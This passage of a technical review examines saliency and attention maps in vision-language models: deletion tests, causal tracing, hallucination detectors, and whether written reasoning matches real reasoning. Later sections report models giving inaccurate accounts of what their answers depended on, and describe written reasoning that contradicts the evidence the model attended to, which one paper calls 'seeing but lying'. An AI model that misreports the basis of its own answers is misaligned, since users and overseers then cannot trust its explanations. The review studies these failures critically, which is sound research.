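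Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention in three VLMs, and accuracy fell by 8.2 to 11.3 points. This shows that the models needed something in those patches. But 30% is a large part of the image, so the size of the drop means little until we compare it with the drop from masking a random 30%.

The largest effect comes from a model trained to attend to the right regions. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (Zhu, Cheng and Zhao, 2026) added a module called a visual grounder to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. As the model reasons, it writes out what to check in the image. The grounder uses this text to guide its attention over the image, then passes the result back to the language model as 32 vectors.

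In the last stage of training, the model earned a reward for a correct answer and a small bonus if the grounder's attention map resembled one from a separate image-text model:

bonus = 0.1 × exp(−D_KL(reference map ‖ grounder's map))

D_KL measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical, so the bonus was at most 0.1. Wrong answers received no bonus.

The team then masked the regions that the grounder attended to most and measured accuracy on V*, the benchmark of very large images.

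| Masking | Accuracy on V* |
|---|---|
| None | 83.8% |
| Random regions, as many as the grounder's | 77.7% |
| Regions with the most grounder attention | 36.5% |

The questions are multiple choice, with two or four options, so 36.5% accuracy is close to guessing. The grounder clearly found regions that the answers depended on. But the fall in accuracy isn't evidence about attention inside an ordinary VLM, because the map comes from an extra module with its own training. An object detector that located the right detail would have caused a similar fall, even if the model hadn't used the detector to answer.

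### What could explain the difference?

Zhu and colleagues' masks lowered accuracy by 47.3 points, 41.2 more than random masks did. In *AnswerMap*, the region marked by attention changed only 10.6 percentage points more TextVQA answers than a random region did. These numbers aren't directly comparable, since a changed answer isn't always wrong, but the gap is large. Both underlying models are from the Qwen3-VL family, so their basic design probably doesn't explain the gap.

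Mask size is also an unlikely explanation. The relevant details on V* are small, so a random mask should do harm mainly when it covers one. If covering the detail has the same effect as the grounder's mask, random masks covered it about 6.1 / 47.3 = 13% of the time. That suggests they hid about an eighth of the picture, much as in *AnswerMap*. The estimate is rough because some questions involve two objects and a mask can cover part of one.

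The task probably matters more. When a question depends on one tiny detail and the map marks it, masking that small region can ruin the answer. When a GQA question asks about the relation between two objects, the model may still have several ways to work out the answer.

Training is another plausible reason the grounder's map is faithful. Zhu and colleagues gave the grounder a bonus for marking the right region, while nobody had trained the attention weights in *AnswerMap* to serve as a map. Removing the bonus lowered the trained model's accuracy on V* only from 83.8% to 82.6%. If the masking test gave the same result without the bonus, the grounder's design or the reward for correct answers would be enough to explain the faithful map.

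The choice of layers and heads could also explain part of the gap. *AnswerMap* uses one map per layer and picks the layer whose map agrees best with pointing, so another layer might have done better at deletion. It also tries choosing localisation heads separately for each picture, but those maps did no better than a random region in the deletion test. Kang and colleagues had already found that this method works much less well than choosing heads from many examples, as Liu and colleagues did for their layers. A fair test of attention would use one set of questions to choose the heads or layers and another for the deletion test.

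The choice of token whose attention is mapped might also matter. The attention maps in *AnswerMap* don't use the generated answer, whereas Hutchinson and colleagues make a separate map for each answer token.

Song and colleagues conclude in *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (September 2026) that there may be no single figure for how faithful attention is. According to *AnswerMap*'s summary of their results, faithfulness varies with the input, and often no single region a model attends to is necessary. An average of 18.8% could therefore combine some questions where attention marks the crucial region with many where no one region is crucial.

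### Tracing causes inside the encoder

Hiding pixels tests the whole model at once. S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, tested individual tokens inside the vision encoder with a method called causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the original picture and record its score, s_clean.
2. Run it on a noisy or blurred copy and record s_corr.
3. Run the copy again, but replace one token's vector in one layer with the vector from the first run. Record s_patch.

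The token's causal contribution is the share of the lost score that it restores:

Γ = (s_patch − s_corr) / (s_clean − s_corr)

Suppose the original score is 0.30 and noise lowers it to 0.18. If restoring one token raises it to 0.24, then Γ is 0.06 / 0.12 = 0.5.

S and colleagues first tested CLIP, whose score measures how well a picture matches a description. They compared each token's Γ with the overlap between its patch and a box around the object described. Over 100 examples, the correlation was only 0.062, and it stayed low in every layer. In five larger VLMs with repeated runs, the average correlations were between −0.02 and 0.09, depending on the model and on how the picture was corrupted. They conclude that a token can matter a great deal without lying on the object, though they describe the evidence from larger models as preliminary.

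Their measure of overlap makes this result harder to interpret. It divides the area that the patch and the box share by the total area they cover, so a patch entirely inside a box the size of 20 patches scores only 1/20 = 0.05. S and colleagues give a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an overlap of 0.049 as an example of a mismatch, but that patch could be completely inside the box. Pooling objects of different sizes can also weaken the correlation, because a patch on a small object scores higher than a patch on a large one. The share of each patch that falls inside the box would be a better measure.

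Other tokens with a high Γ didn't overlap the box, so the mismatch is at least partly real. This doesn't prove that the model relied on the background, because the encoder mixes information between patches. Restoring a background token can therefore bring back information about the object, and the map then shows the causal contribution in the wrong place. A pixel deletion test on the same pictures would show whether the model also needed the background itself.

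### Eight methods on one benchmark

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that deletion and insertion tests fail when the question reveals the answer. If the text alone keeps the probability of the answer at 1, removing image regions doesn't change it. Every map, even a random one, then gets a deletion score of 1, which is the worst possible, and an insertion score of 1, which is the best possible.

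For example, they treat the box that a person drew around a tennis racket as a perfect map and show that the deletion curve stays almost flat. But the box is perfect only in plausibility. If the model answers "yes" to "Is there a tennis racket?" whatever the picture shows, its answer doesn't depend on the racket, and the map should fail the deletion test. The objection is stronger when the model does use the racket but could also have answered from the text. Hiding the racket then leaves the answer unchanged, even though the map was faithful.

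Ky and colleagues propose a score that removes parts of the image and the text together. For a method that ranks both image patches and words, let f be the probability of the answer with everything present. Let f_I, f_T and f_IT be the probabilities without the top-ranked patches, without the top-ranked words, and without either. The deletion half of the score is

f_IT − f_I − f_T + f

averaged over the share removed. The insertion half uses the same pattern, starting from an empty input, and the final score is the average of the two.

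If the model needs both the cup and the word "cup", then f is 1 and the other three terms are 0, so the result is 1. If either is enough by itself, then f, f_I and f_T are all 1 and f_IT is 0, so the result is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. A faithful ranking removes the crucial patches and words early, so the result is −1 for most of the test. A random ranking reaches −1 later and scores higher. The new score therefore still penalizes faithful maps when the image and text are redundant. It measures whether a method finds image regions and words that work only in combination, and a map can be faithful without doing that.

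They tested eight methods on three VLMs with 2 to 7 billion parameters. AttnLRP, which passes the output score back through the layers, had the best average score at 0.102. Random rankings scored 0.073. The table shows four of their results next to the deletion results from *AnswerMap*.

| Method | Answers changed on TextVQA (*AnswerMap*) | Combined score (Ky and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.2% | 0.073 |
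| Attention rollout | 9.5% | 0.101 |
| Relevance propagation | 36.8% | 0.099 |
| Token Activation Map | 33.2% | 0.081 |

Rollout was barely better than random in one test and almost the best in the other. The tests used different models and questions, and they also measure different things. A method can raise its combined score by ranking the words of the question well, even if its map of the picture is poor. The gap between the best method and random was also small, less than a third of the standard deviation across questions, which was about 0.1.

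The team also ranked the methods using image removal alone and text removal alone. The two rankings were unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of −0.06. Ky and colleagues call this an "evaluation collapse". But a method may be better at scoring patches than words, and the estimate is imprecise because there are so few methods. On MMStar, a benchmark designed to require the image, tau was 0.50 but still not statistically significant.

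### Judging a map by the score it was made for

Xing and colleagues avoid most of the flat curves by leaving out questions their models could answer without the image. Their MMVP results below list the deletion score first (lower is better) and the insertion score second (higher is better). The integrated attributions method accumulates gradients over many intermediate steps.

| Map | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-OneVision | Cambrian |
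|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.679 / 0.441 | 0.341 / 0.501 | 0.416 / 0.513 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.778 / 0.418 | 0.528 / 0.589 | not applicable |
| Integrated attributions | 0.401 / 0.805 | 0.576 / 0.551 | not applicable |
| Optimised mask | 0.366 / 0.811 | 0.305 / 0.778 | 0.375 / 0.657 |

The optimised mask scores best in every comparison, but the search that produces it optimises nearly the same quantities that the deletion and insertion scores measure. The result confirms that the search works. It is weaker evidence that the mask shows what the model normally relies on, because a search with access to gradients can also find odd patterns of blur that happen to disrupt its output. The penalty for rough masks reduces this risk.

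A more independent test would make the mask with blur, then replace the same region with grey paint or a realistic background. If the answer still changed, a quirk of blurring would be unlikely to explain it. Occlusion has a milder version of the same advantage in *AnswerMap* because it chooses its cells by painting them grey one at a time.

The ranking of the other methods also can't be assumed to hold from one model to another, or even between the deletion and insertion halves of the same test. Relevance propagation did worst on LLaVA-1.5, even though it beat all the attention maps on Qwen3-VL-4B. On LLaVA-OneVision, Grad-CAM had the best deletion score of the three other methods but the worst insertion score. It marked regions the model needed, but those regions weren't enough to restore the answer.

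### When a faithful map fails and an unfaithful one passes

A picture can also contain the same information twice. In the street scene with two identical speed-limit signs, suppose the model reads only the first sign and a faithful map marks only that one. Hiding the first sign leaves the answer unchanged because the model can read the second, so the map fails the deletion test. A map that marks both signs passes, although the model used only one. The test shows whether the model can answer without the marked region, which isn't always the same as whether it used that region when it was visible.

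Deletion can also change an answer that didn't depend on the image. In *AnswerMap*, hiding the marked region changed 22.0% of the TextVQA answers that had stayed the same when the program removed the entire picture. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the figure was 31.1%. Hiding random regions changed only about 2% of these answers, so grey paint alone doesn't explain the effect. The model may make a good guess when it has no picture, but read some other text when only the right words are hidden. For example, if a photograph shows a shop sign and a street sign, a model asked for the shop's name may give the street's name once the shop sign is hidden, even though it might have guessed the shop's name correctly with no picture.

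## Does attention to the right region mean the answer is right?

Whether a saliency map marks the right region or the wrong one, the model's answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right region | LLaVA-1.5 focuses on the objects it has to count and counts them correctly | PaliGemma focuses on a dog with a red collar and answers that it has no collar |
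| Wrong region | LLaVA-1.5 counts correctly while focusing on an irrelevant part of the picture | LLaVA-OneVision focuses on the centre of a flower and gives yellow as the colour of its petals |

The counting and flower examples come from Xing and colleagues, whose maps mark the regions an answer depends on. The dog example, from *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), is based on an attention map.

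To know whether a good map makes an answer more trustworthy, we need to know how often each combination occurs. Suppose 100 answers divide up like this:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right region | 45 | 15 |
| Wrong region | 30 | 10 |

The model is right 75% of the time whether or not it attends to the right region, so the map gives no information about whether to trust an answer. This is true even though most of the right answers (45 of 75) come with the right region.

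Xing and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 questions into these four groups. They also divided the questions into five types: spatial, attribute, counting, global context and reasoning. People then judged whether each model's focus region matched human intuition.

On questions about the overall scene, all three models tended to answer correctly and focus on plausible regions. On spatial and reasoning questions, they often focused on the right region but still got the answer wrong. LLaVA-1.5 was less likely than the others to find the most relevant region. LLaVA-OneVision focused on more plausible regions for most types of question, but this didn't always make it more accurate. Cambrian counted well but often focused on regions that people wouldn't choose.

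These judgements measure plausibility, and for some types of question, such as those about the whole scene, almost any region looks plausible. Cambrian's odd regions may also be partly due to inaccurate maps, since its maps had the lowest insertion score of the three models on MMVP. The sample is also small. If each type had 20 questions, a rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The team had already removed questions that the models could answer about as confidently with a blurred picture, so the sample leaves out most right answers that came from a language prior.

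### Does sharp attention predict a right answer?

Mann and colleagues ran a larger test of the common assumption that an answer is more reliable when the model's attention is concentrated. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Their main analysis covers 3,090 items: 1,000 POPE questions about whether an object is in a picture, 90 open-ended questions, 1,000 counting questions and 1,000 spatial questions.

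They describe the shape of each attention map with two numbers. Spatial entropy measures how widely attention spreads over the patches:

H = −Σ m_s log m_s

where m_s is patch s's share of the attention on the image. H is 0 if one patch has all the attention and log N if N patches share it equally. For LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches, the maximum is 6.36.

The other number, C, is the number of separate bright areas minus 1, so a map with a single bright area has C = 0. To find these areas, the program keeps the patches that make up the top 30% of the attention and groups the ones that share an edge.

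Neither C nor entropy predicted whether the answer was right. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for C (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). Even a correlation of −0.047 would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in correctness.

A correlation near zero can hide opposite effects that cancel out. Sharp attention suits a question about one object, while scattered attention suits a question like "Is this a rainy day?". Mann and colleagues found scattered attention (H above 4.5) in about 22% of the right answers they examined, mostly on questions about the background. In about 15% of the failures, attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one of these, the model attended to a chair but answered "No" when asked "Is there a chair?".

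Different types of question can't fully explain the result, however, because the two measures also failed on POPE alone, with an AUROC of 0.501 to 0.505 in all three models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. But even POPE includes questions about both present and absent objects. When the object is absent, there is no right region, and a model that correctly answers "no" might have scattered attention. Separate results for present and absent objects would be useful.

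### Sharpness is not location

Neither measure takes into account where the relevant object is. If attention is spread equally over four neighbouring patches, H is log 4, or 1.39, and C is 0, whether those patches show the cup or the bare wall. A strong attention sink can also make a map look sharp. The experiment therefore tests whether concentrated attention predicts right answers, not whether attention to the right region does.

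In the dog example, the attention entropy was 0.321, among the lowest 15%, which Mann and colleagues treat as textbook focus. By their formula, that is as concentrated as attention spread evenly over about 1.4 patches (e^0.321). Such a narrow peak would hardly cover a dog. It could be on the collar, another part of the dog, or an attention sink.

A trained classifier might find patterns that entropy and C miss. Mann and colleagues first trained one on 11 features of the attention maps, and it was right 52–55% of the time, close to chance. They then trained a small neural network on LLaVA-1.5's full maps from all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per question. It reached an AUROC of 0.725 on POPE, so the maps contain some information about correctness. The network's input showed where the attention was but not where the object was.

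A similar classifier, or probe, did much better with the model's hidden states:

| Signal, AUROC on POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the attention map | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement between ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on the best layer's hidden state | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

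But the model's own confidence beat the probe in three of six comparisons on TextVQA and VQAv2, a broad set of questions about photographs. For PaliGemma on VQAv2, confidence scored 0.892 and the probe 0.795.

Mann and colleagues argue that attention retrieves information from the image, but the model can still misinterpret it during later processing. To trace this, they applied the output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the dog example, "Yes" became more likely over the first ten layers, then lost that gain by layer 14. In another example, LLaVA's attention formed three separate areas on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

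At the layer where right and wrong answers separated most, feed-forward layers contributed 82.1% of the growth in the right answer's lead in LLaVA and 68.2% in Qwen2-VL. They contributed 47.6% in PaliGemma, where attention contributed about half, so the explanation fits that model less well.

Neither paper reports a random-patch control for the test that masked the most-attended 30% of patches. In that test, accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The papers' random controls disable entries of the hidden state instead of masking patches.

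The nearest substitute comes from *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), where blacking out half of each picture lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on POPE from 94% to 87%. A smaller mask would probably lower accuracy by less than seven points, so the 8.2-point loss from masking the most-attended 30% suggests that these patches matter more than average. The comparison is rough because the masks and questions differed.

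### Attention to the evidence in wrong answers

According to Mann and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's attention sharpens at layer 2 and then stays about equally sharp for about 28 layers. They take this as a sign that attention settles early and then stops updating. But attention can move to a different object without becoming sharper or more diffuse. Liu and colleagues, who highlighted the evidence in pictures to correct wrong answers, found that LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention matched the evidence best in layers 14, 15, 17 and 19.

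One study used questions for which people had drawn boxes around the evidence in the image. For each layer, the researchers compared the average attention on image tokens inside and outside the boxes, separately for right and wrong answers. Across six models and four sets of questions, deeper layers attended more to the evidence than to the rest of the image even when the answer was wrong, a pattern the researchers call "seeing but not believing".

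The paper plots this comparison layer by layer but gives no summary number for the wrong answers alone. It reports AUROCs for right and wrong answers together. Here the AUROC is the probability that a patch of evidence gets more attention than a patch that isn't evidence. For the best layers, it ranged from 0.80 in Gemma 3 4B to 0.92 in the two LLaVA-1.5 models.

Those figures could be high even if attention missed the evidence in most wrong answers, provided that wrong answers were rare. Gemma 3 4B's results on InfographicVQA, a set of questions about infographics, allow a stricter check. Only 35% of its answers exactly matched the reference, and the AUROC of its attention was 0.73. Suppose attention had been perfect for every right answer. To bring the average to 0.73, the AUROC for the wrong answers would still have to be at least

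(0.73 − 0.35) / 0.65 ≈ 0.58

If both figures come from the same questions, attention must have favoured the evidence at least slightly in wrong answers too.

At an AUROC of 0.9, more than 50 irrelevant patches in a 576-patch image would still get more attention than a typical patch of evidence. High attention to a word also doesn't mean the model could read it. LLaVA-1.5 answered many more questions correctly when Zhang and colleagues enlarged the relevant text, so some cases of "seeing" may involve words too small for the model to read.

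Liu and colleagues' examples suggest other causes as well. In one, the model refused to answer although the evidence was there. Its prompt allowed it to refuse if it found nothing relevant. In another, the model attended to the evidence, but a language prior seems to have determined the answer. It connected the brand name "logitech" with a "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

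Another experiment gives reason to doubt that the distribution of attention matters much. In *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced learned attention weights with preset values such as random noise. On most datasets, the models did about as well as before or better. Xi and colleagues conclude that current models misallocate attention and that much of it is redundant.

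Replacing the weights doesn't measure where they were concentrated, so this result need not contradict the finding that deep layers attend to the evidence. If noise works as well as the learned weights, those weights may have been concentrated on the wrong patches, or on the right ones with little benefit because other tokens carried the same information. The experiment is therefore better evidence for redundancy than for the claim that models attend too little to the regions they need.

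The result must also depend on which attention weights are replaced. When Kang and colleagues moved attention away from sinks in every head, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce usable answers.

### Right answers without the object

A right answer may not depend on the object that the map marks, as in the white-cup example. Lan and colleagues tested for this dependence without making maps. They took POPE questions about objects that were in the picture, such as a baseball glove, and hid or replaced the object. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers.

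| Model | Object visible | Object painted black | Box around it painted black | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 97 | 87 | 71 | 63 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96 | 83 | 59 | 50 |
| InternVL3-8B | 97 | 80 | 57 | 37 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 | 90 | 74 | 35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 99 | 94 | 84 | 34 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93 | 75 | 44 | 27 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 94 | 67 | 46 | not tested |

Silhouettes may explain some of the "yes" answers for objects painted black.

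The replacement test is the most informative. An image generator swapped the object for an unrelated one, so the right answer became "no", but the models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. For ordinary pictures, the overall accuracies imply a false "yes" rate of roughly 10% or less, if half of the questions are about absent objects. The rest of the scene, such as a batter on a baseball field, probably explains the extra "yes" answers. Some of them could also be correct, if the picture contained a second glove that the program missed.

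Lan and colleagues also measured how far the models' confidence changed, using the margin

Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no)

Suppose painting over the glove lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.70. The margin falls from 2.94 to 0.85, but the answer is still "yes". The measured margins also fell when the object was hidden, but mostly stayed above zero.

The title *Seeing without Looking* overstates the paper's results. Without any image, the models' accuracy on POPE dropped to 50–57%, close to guessing, so they did need the image, though not much of it. When the team deleted a random 75% of the image tokens, LLaVA-1.5-7B and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lost only about three points. Lan and colleagues point out that the encoder may already have spread information about the object to the remaining tokens.

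The models also rarely chose "unknown" when it was offered as a third option and no image was given. Six of the seven never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time.

### Detecting hallucinations from maps

If attention behaves differently when a model names an object that isn't there, a program could use the difference as a warning. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, built a detector called CADMP on this idea. It works in four steps:

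1. Make an attention map for each layer, averaged over heads, at the position that produces the object's name or the yes/no answer.
2. Measure how far each map differs from the one before it. This is the attention drift.
3. Find the largest drift, take the map just before it, and paint the 30% of the picture with the most attention grey. Record how much the probability of the same word falls.
4. Give the drifts, the two probabilities and their difference to a small neural network trained to recognise hallucinations.

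For layer i, the drift is

K_i = Σ p_i(x) log [p_i(x) / p_(i−1)(x)]

where p_i(x) is the share of attention on image token x. Suppose one layer puts 0.6 of its attention on the cup and 0.4 on the wall, and the next puts 0.2 on the cup and 0.8 on the wall. The drift is 0.2 log(0.2/0.6) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.4) = 0.33. Swapping the cup and the wall gives the same number, so drift measures how much attention moved but not whether it moved towards the object. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, drift was larger on average for hallucinated objects, especially around layers 8 to 16.

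The table lists CADMP's AUROC first, then the AUROC of a much simpler signal, the uncertainty in the model's output probabilities. Pascal VOC is a set of labelled photographs, used here for questions about whether an object is present.

| Task | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects named in captions | 0.874 / 0.726 | 0.826 / 0.654 | 0.871 / 0.624 |
| POPE | 0.814 / 0.811 | 0.825 / 0.808 | 0.811 / 0.832 |
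| Pascal VOC | 0.949 / 0.858 | 0.921 / 0.909 | 0.928 / 0.899 |

CADMP helps most with captions. On POPE, it does about as well as output uncertainty alone, so the attention maps and masking add little there.

Other attention signals in the same experiments did better than map shape did in Mann and colleagues' work. One of them, the total share of attention on the image, reached 0.809 for LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. The amount of attention on the image may therefore help detect hallucinations, even if the sharpness of that attention does not.

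The two teams disagree about output uncertainty. On POPE with LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mann and colleagues found it no better than chance (0.502), while the table above gives 0.811. Mann and colleagues used only POPE's adversarial questions, about absent objects that often appear alongside the ones in the picture, which may explain part of the gap. But the gap is large enough that their comparisons between signals need repeating.

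CADMP's masking step is based on the assumption that hiding the attended region lowers the probability of a real object more than that of a hallucinated one. *AnswerMap* found the opposite with its own maps, where hiding the marked region changed false "yes" answers more often than true ones. CADMP's neural network can learn from a difference in either direction, so its accuracy doesn't confirm the assumption.

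The height of the peak on AnswerMap's map is a simpler warning sign, with an AUROC of 0.833 on POPE. On that benchmark, AnswerMap's questions about strips repeat the original question for smaller pieces of the picture, so the result may come more from the repeated questions than from the location the map marks.

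## Can a map show whether the stated reasoning is the real reasoning?

Many VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a photograph shows an upright traffic light with the top lamp lit, and someone asks a model whether the driver should stop. The model writes "The light is red, so the driver must stop", and a saliency map marks the top lamp. The map fits the sentence, but concluding that the model used the reasoning it wrote depends on four claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

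| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The map marks the lamp | The map itself |
| The answer depended on the lamp | Hiding the lamp changes the answer more often than hiding a random region of equal size |
| The answer depended on the lamp's colour | Changing only the colour changes the answer |
| The model went from "red" to "stop" as the text describes | Changing "red" in the written reasoning changes the answer to match |

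An attention map can support only the first claim. A deletion test, or a map made by hiding regions, can support the second. The other two need different experiments, because a heat map gives each place a single number, which doesn't show which feature the model read there or what it inferred from it.

### Colour or position?

Red is always at the top of an upright traffic light, so a model could learn to stop either when the red lamp is lit or when the top lamp is lit, whatever its color. Edited pictures can show which rule the model learned.

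| Lit lamp | Answer if the model uses colour | Answer if it uses position |
|---|---|---|
| Red, at the top | Stop | Stop |
| Green, at the top | Go | Stop |
| Red, at the bottom | Stop | Go |
| Green, at the bottom | Go | Go |

Ordinary photographs show only the cases in the first and last rows, where the rules agree. Both rules use the lit lamp, so a faithful map could look the same for either. Painting the lamp grey doesn't tell the rules apart, because it removes the colour and also hides which lamp was lit.

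A model may also use both cues. The two middle rows then show which cue it follows when they conflict, but the other cue might still have been enough by itself. A black-and-white photograph would test position alone, and a close-up of the lit lamp without its housing would test colour alone.

Even if the answer depends on colour, the model may have computed "stop" before it wrote any reasoning. To check, we could change "red" to "green" in the written reasoning, leave the picture alone, and let the model continue. If it now answers "go", the answer depends on the written word. If it still answers "stop", we can't tell whether the edited word had no effect or the model used the picture again to correct it. Blocking attention to the picture after the edited word would rule out that correction.

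A map is more useful for casting doubt on written reasoning than for confirming it. If the reasoning cites a lamp but hiding the lamp never changes the answer, then the stated reason made no difference.

### Right region, wrong description

*SPD-Faith Bench* (Lv, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests written reasoning with spot-the-difference puzzles. A model can't rely much on a language prior when it compares two nearly identical pictures. The benchmark has 3,000 image pairs, made by recolouring, removing or moving objects in realistic images, and people checked the edits. Some pairs have one difference, at three levels of difficulty, and others have two to five.

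One test asks a model whether two pictures are the same and, separately, whether they are different. A model contradicts itself if it says "yes" to both. GPT-4o contradicted itself on 5.0% of easy pairs and 22.8% of hard ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 16.5% and 37.5%. Lv and colleagues conclude that models that can't see a small difference fall back on guesses or language priors.

But the rate rose in only five of the 12 models and fell in the other seven. For MiniCPM-V-2.6, it dropped from 23.0% to 10.9%, plausibly because the model often missed changes between the pictures. It detected a difference in only 31.2% of the pairs that had several. A model that overlooks a small change can consistently say that the pictures are the same, which is wrong but not contradictory, so consistent answers are weak evidence of faithful reasoning.

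Another score measures how well the written reasoning matches the real differences between the pictures. GLM-4.5V, an open model, scored highest, at 58.3%, although it noticed that something had changed in 92.5% of the pairs. The paper calls this gap "seeing but lying". A simpler explanation is that noticing a change is easier than describing every change. GLM-4.5V named only 57.2% of the kinds of object that had changed, so much of the gap may come from differences it never found. The score also compares the text with the pictures, so it measures whether the reasoning is accurate, not whether the model used that reasoning to reach its answer.

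Lv and colleagues then compare attention maps with Token Activation Maps for individual failures. In some, the model hardly attended to the changed region, while in others it attended to the right region but gave the wrong attribute, as if it had attended to the red lamp and written "green". These are examples, and the main results don't show how common they are.

The paper interprets them as rationalisation, in which a plausible explanation overrides the evidence the model attended to. The maps can't establish this, because the model may have attended to the object and misread it, in which case the text reflects a real mistake. To show rationalisation, we'd need signs that the model represented the correct attribute at some point. For example, a probe might recover the correct colour from its hidden states, or the model might name the colour correctly when asked only about that.

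The team also tries to bring the text closer to the evidence without retraining. Their method, SAGE, raises attention to the image and slightly weakens the feed-forward layers. It also runs the model on a second copy of the picture, with the area that both kinds of map mark painted over. Each word's logit then becomes

new logit = L + 0.5 × max(0, L − L_masked)

If "red" has a logit of 5 with the lamp visible and 2 with it hidden, its new logit is 6.5. Words whose logits stay the same when the marked area is hidden gain nothing. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SAGE raised the share of consistent answers from 38.2% to 43.8%, and the match between the reasoning and the real differences from 29.5% to 33.7%.

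### Can models report which input mattered?

Written reasoning implies a claim about what the answer depended on. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, test a simpler claim of this kind, about whole inputs instead of regions. They gave ten VLMs two inputs, such as a film's plot summary and its poster, and asked for the film's genres. They also asked each model to predict what it would have answered from each input alone, then compared these predictions with its actual answers.

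Suppose a model is given a film's plot and poster, answers "comedy and romance", and reports that the plot alone would have given the same answer. If it answers "comedy" when given only the plot and "drama" when given only the poster, neither input was sufficient by itself, and the model's report was wrong.

On 300 films, the models' behaviour showed that neither input alone was sufficient for 38% of the answers, but their reports gave this result for only 14.3%. These overall rates don't show which reports were wrong, but the difference means that at least 23.7% of them didn't match the models' behaviour.

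Two other tasks presented the same mathematical problem as text and as an image. On a network-flow problem, the models claimed 88.3% of the time that either version would give the same answer, but this was true only 54.6% of the time. On 55 driving questions with the camera views split into two halves, the models underestimated the agreement. They claimed that either half would give the same answer for 41.3% of the questions, but this was true for 59.3%.

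Javadov and colleagues also gave the models one input and asked whether adding the other would change the answer. They then added it.

| Task | Answers that changed (median) |
|---|---|
| Film genres | 70.1% |
| Network flow | 34.4% |
| Driving questions | 28.7% |
| Odd or even function | 7.4% |

The models' median predicted rate was never above 9.6%, and it was zero on both mathematical tasks. Actual changes outnumbered predicted ones in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input. In the other two, no answers changed.

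Some of the gap between predicted and actual changes comes from the study's design. Adding a single genre counts as a changed answer, which inflates the figure for films. The prompt also included a hint that repeating the answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing this hint for two models raised the median predicted change for films from 10.3% to 32.0%. Across all the alternative wordings, actual changes still exceeded predicted ones in 52 of 64 combinations. The original answer and the one with both inputs also came from different prompts, so the difference in prompts may have caused some of the changes.

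It should be easier for a model to report which input affected its answer than which patch of an image did, or which colour on that patch. If a model often gets the easier report wrong, there is little reason to accept an explanation like "because the light is red" without testing it. But the experiment didn't ask about image regions, and models could be better at explaining one visible feature than at predicting their answers to inputs they haven't seen.

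### Does the reasoning carry the visual evidence?

Suppose a model writes "the lamp is red" and then answers "stop". It may take the colour from its own words, or it may take it from the image again. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* separates these routes by blocking attention to the image at different points in the answer. The measure is

knockout loss = accuracy with access − accuracy with access blocked

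In the main experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-32B counted objects, either directly or after up to 120 words of reasoning. Direct answers were less accurate when the question tokens couldn't attend to the image. Blocking only the answer tokens had no measurable effect, so the model had already extracted the information it needed from the image while processing the question. An explanation that such a model writes after its answer can't have produced that answer.

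When the model reasoned first, blocking the image during the answer did lower accuracy. In computer-generated scenes, blocking the image only after the model had written 32 tokens still caused about two thirds of the original loss, while blocking it after 64 tokens caused little. The model was therefore still taking in visual information as it wrote, so the reasoning wasn't just added to a finished answer. On photographs, however, the model was no more accurate with reasoning than without it.

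Further tests varied what the text contained. In one, the model first said which quarter of a scene contained a yellow star, then counted the green objects in that quarter. When the first reply was a correct "lower left", blocking the image still hurt the count, because the reply contained no colours. A reply of the same length that listed shapes didn't help either. When the reply listed the objects' colours, blocking the image barely hurt the count. The model could therefore work from a written description only if it included the property needed for the task.

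The closest test of our fourth claim replaces the image tokens' stored keys and values with those from another scene. When this was done before the model had written the colours it needed, its count shifted towards the number in the other scene. The swap had less effect after the colours were written, which is what we'd expect if the model was then relying on them instead of the image.

Even then, the written reasoning is incomplete. A model can depend more or less on the image after the same written text, so some of the information must be in the hidden states, which a reader can't see.

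### Training the map to follow the reasoning

If maps and written reasoning don't agree by default, training might make them agree. Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, start with a map that follows image information through the reasoning to the answer. An image token p contributes directly to the logit of a word by

c_p = Σ α_p (u · W_o W_v h_p)

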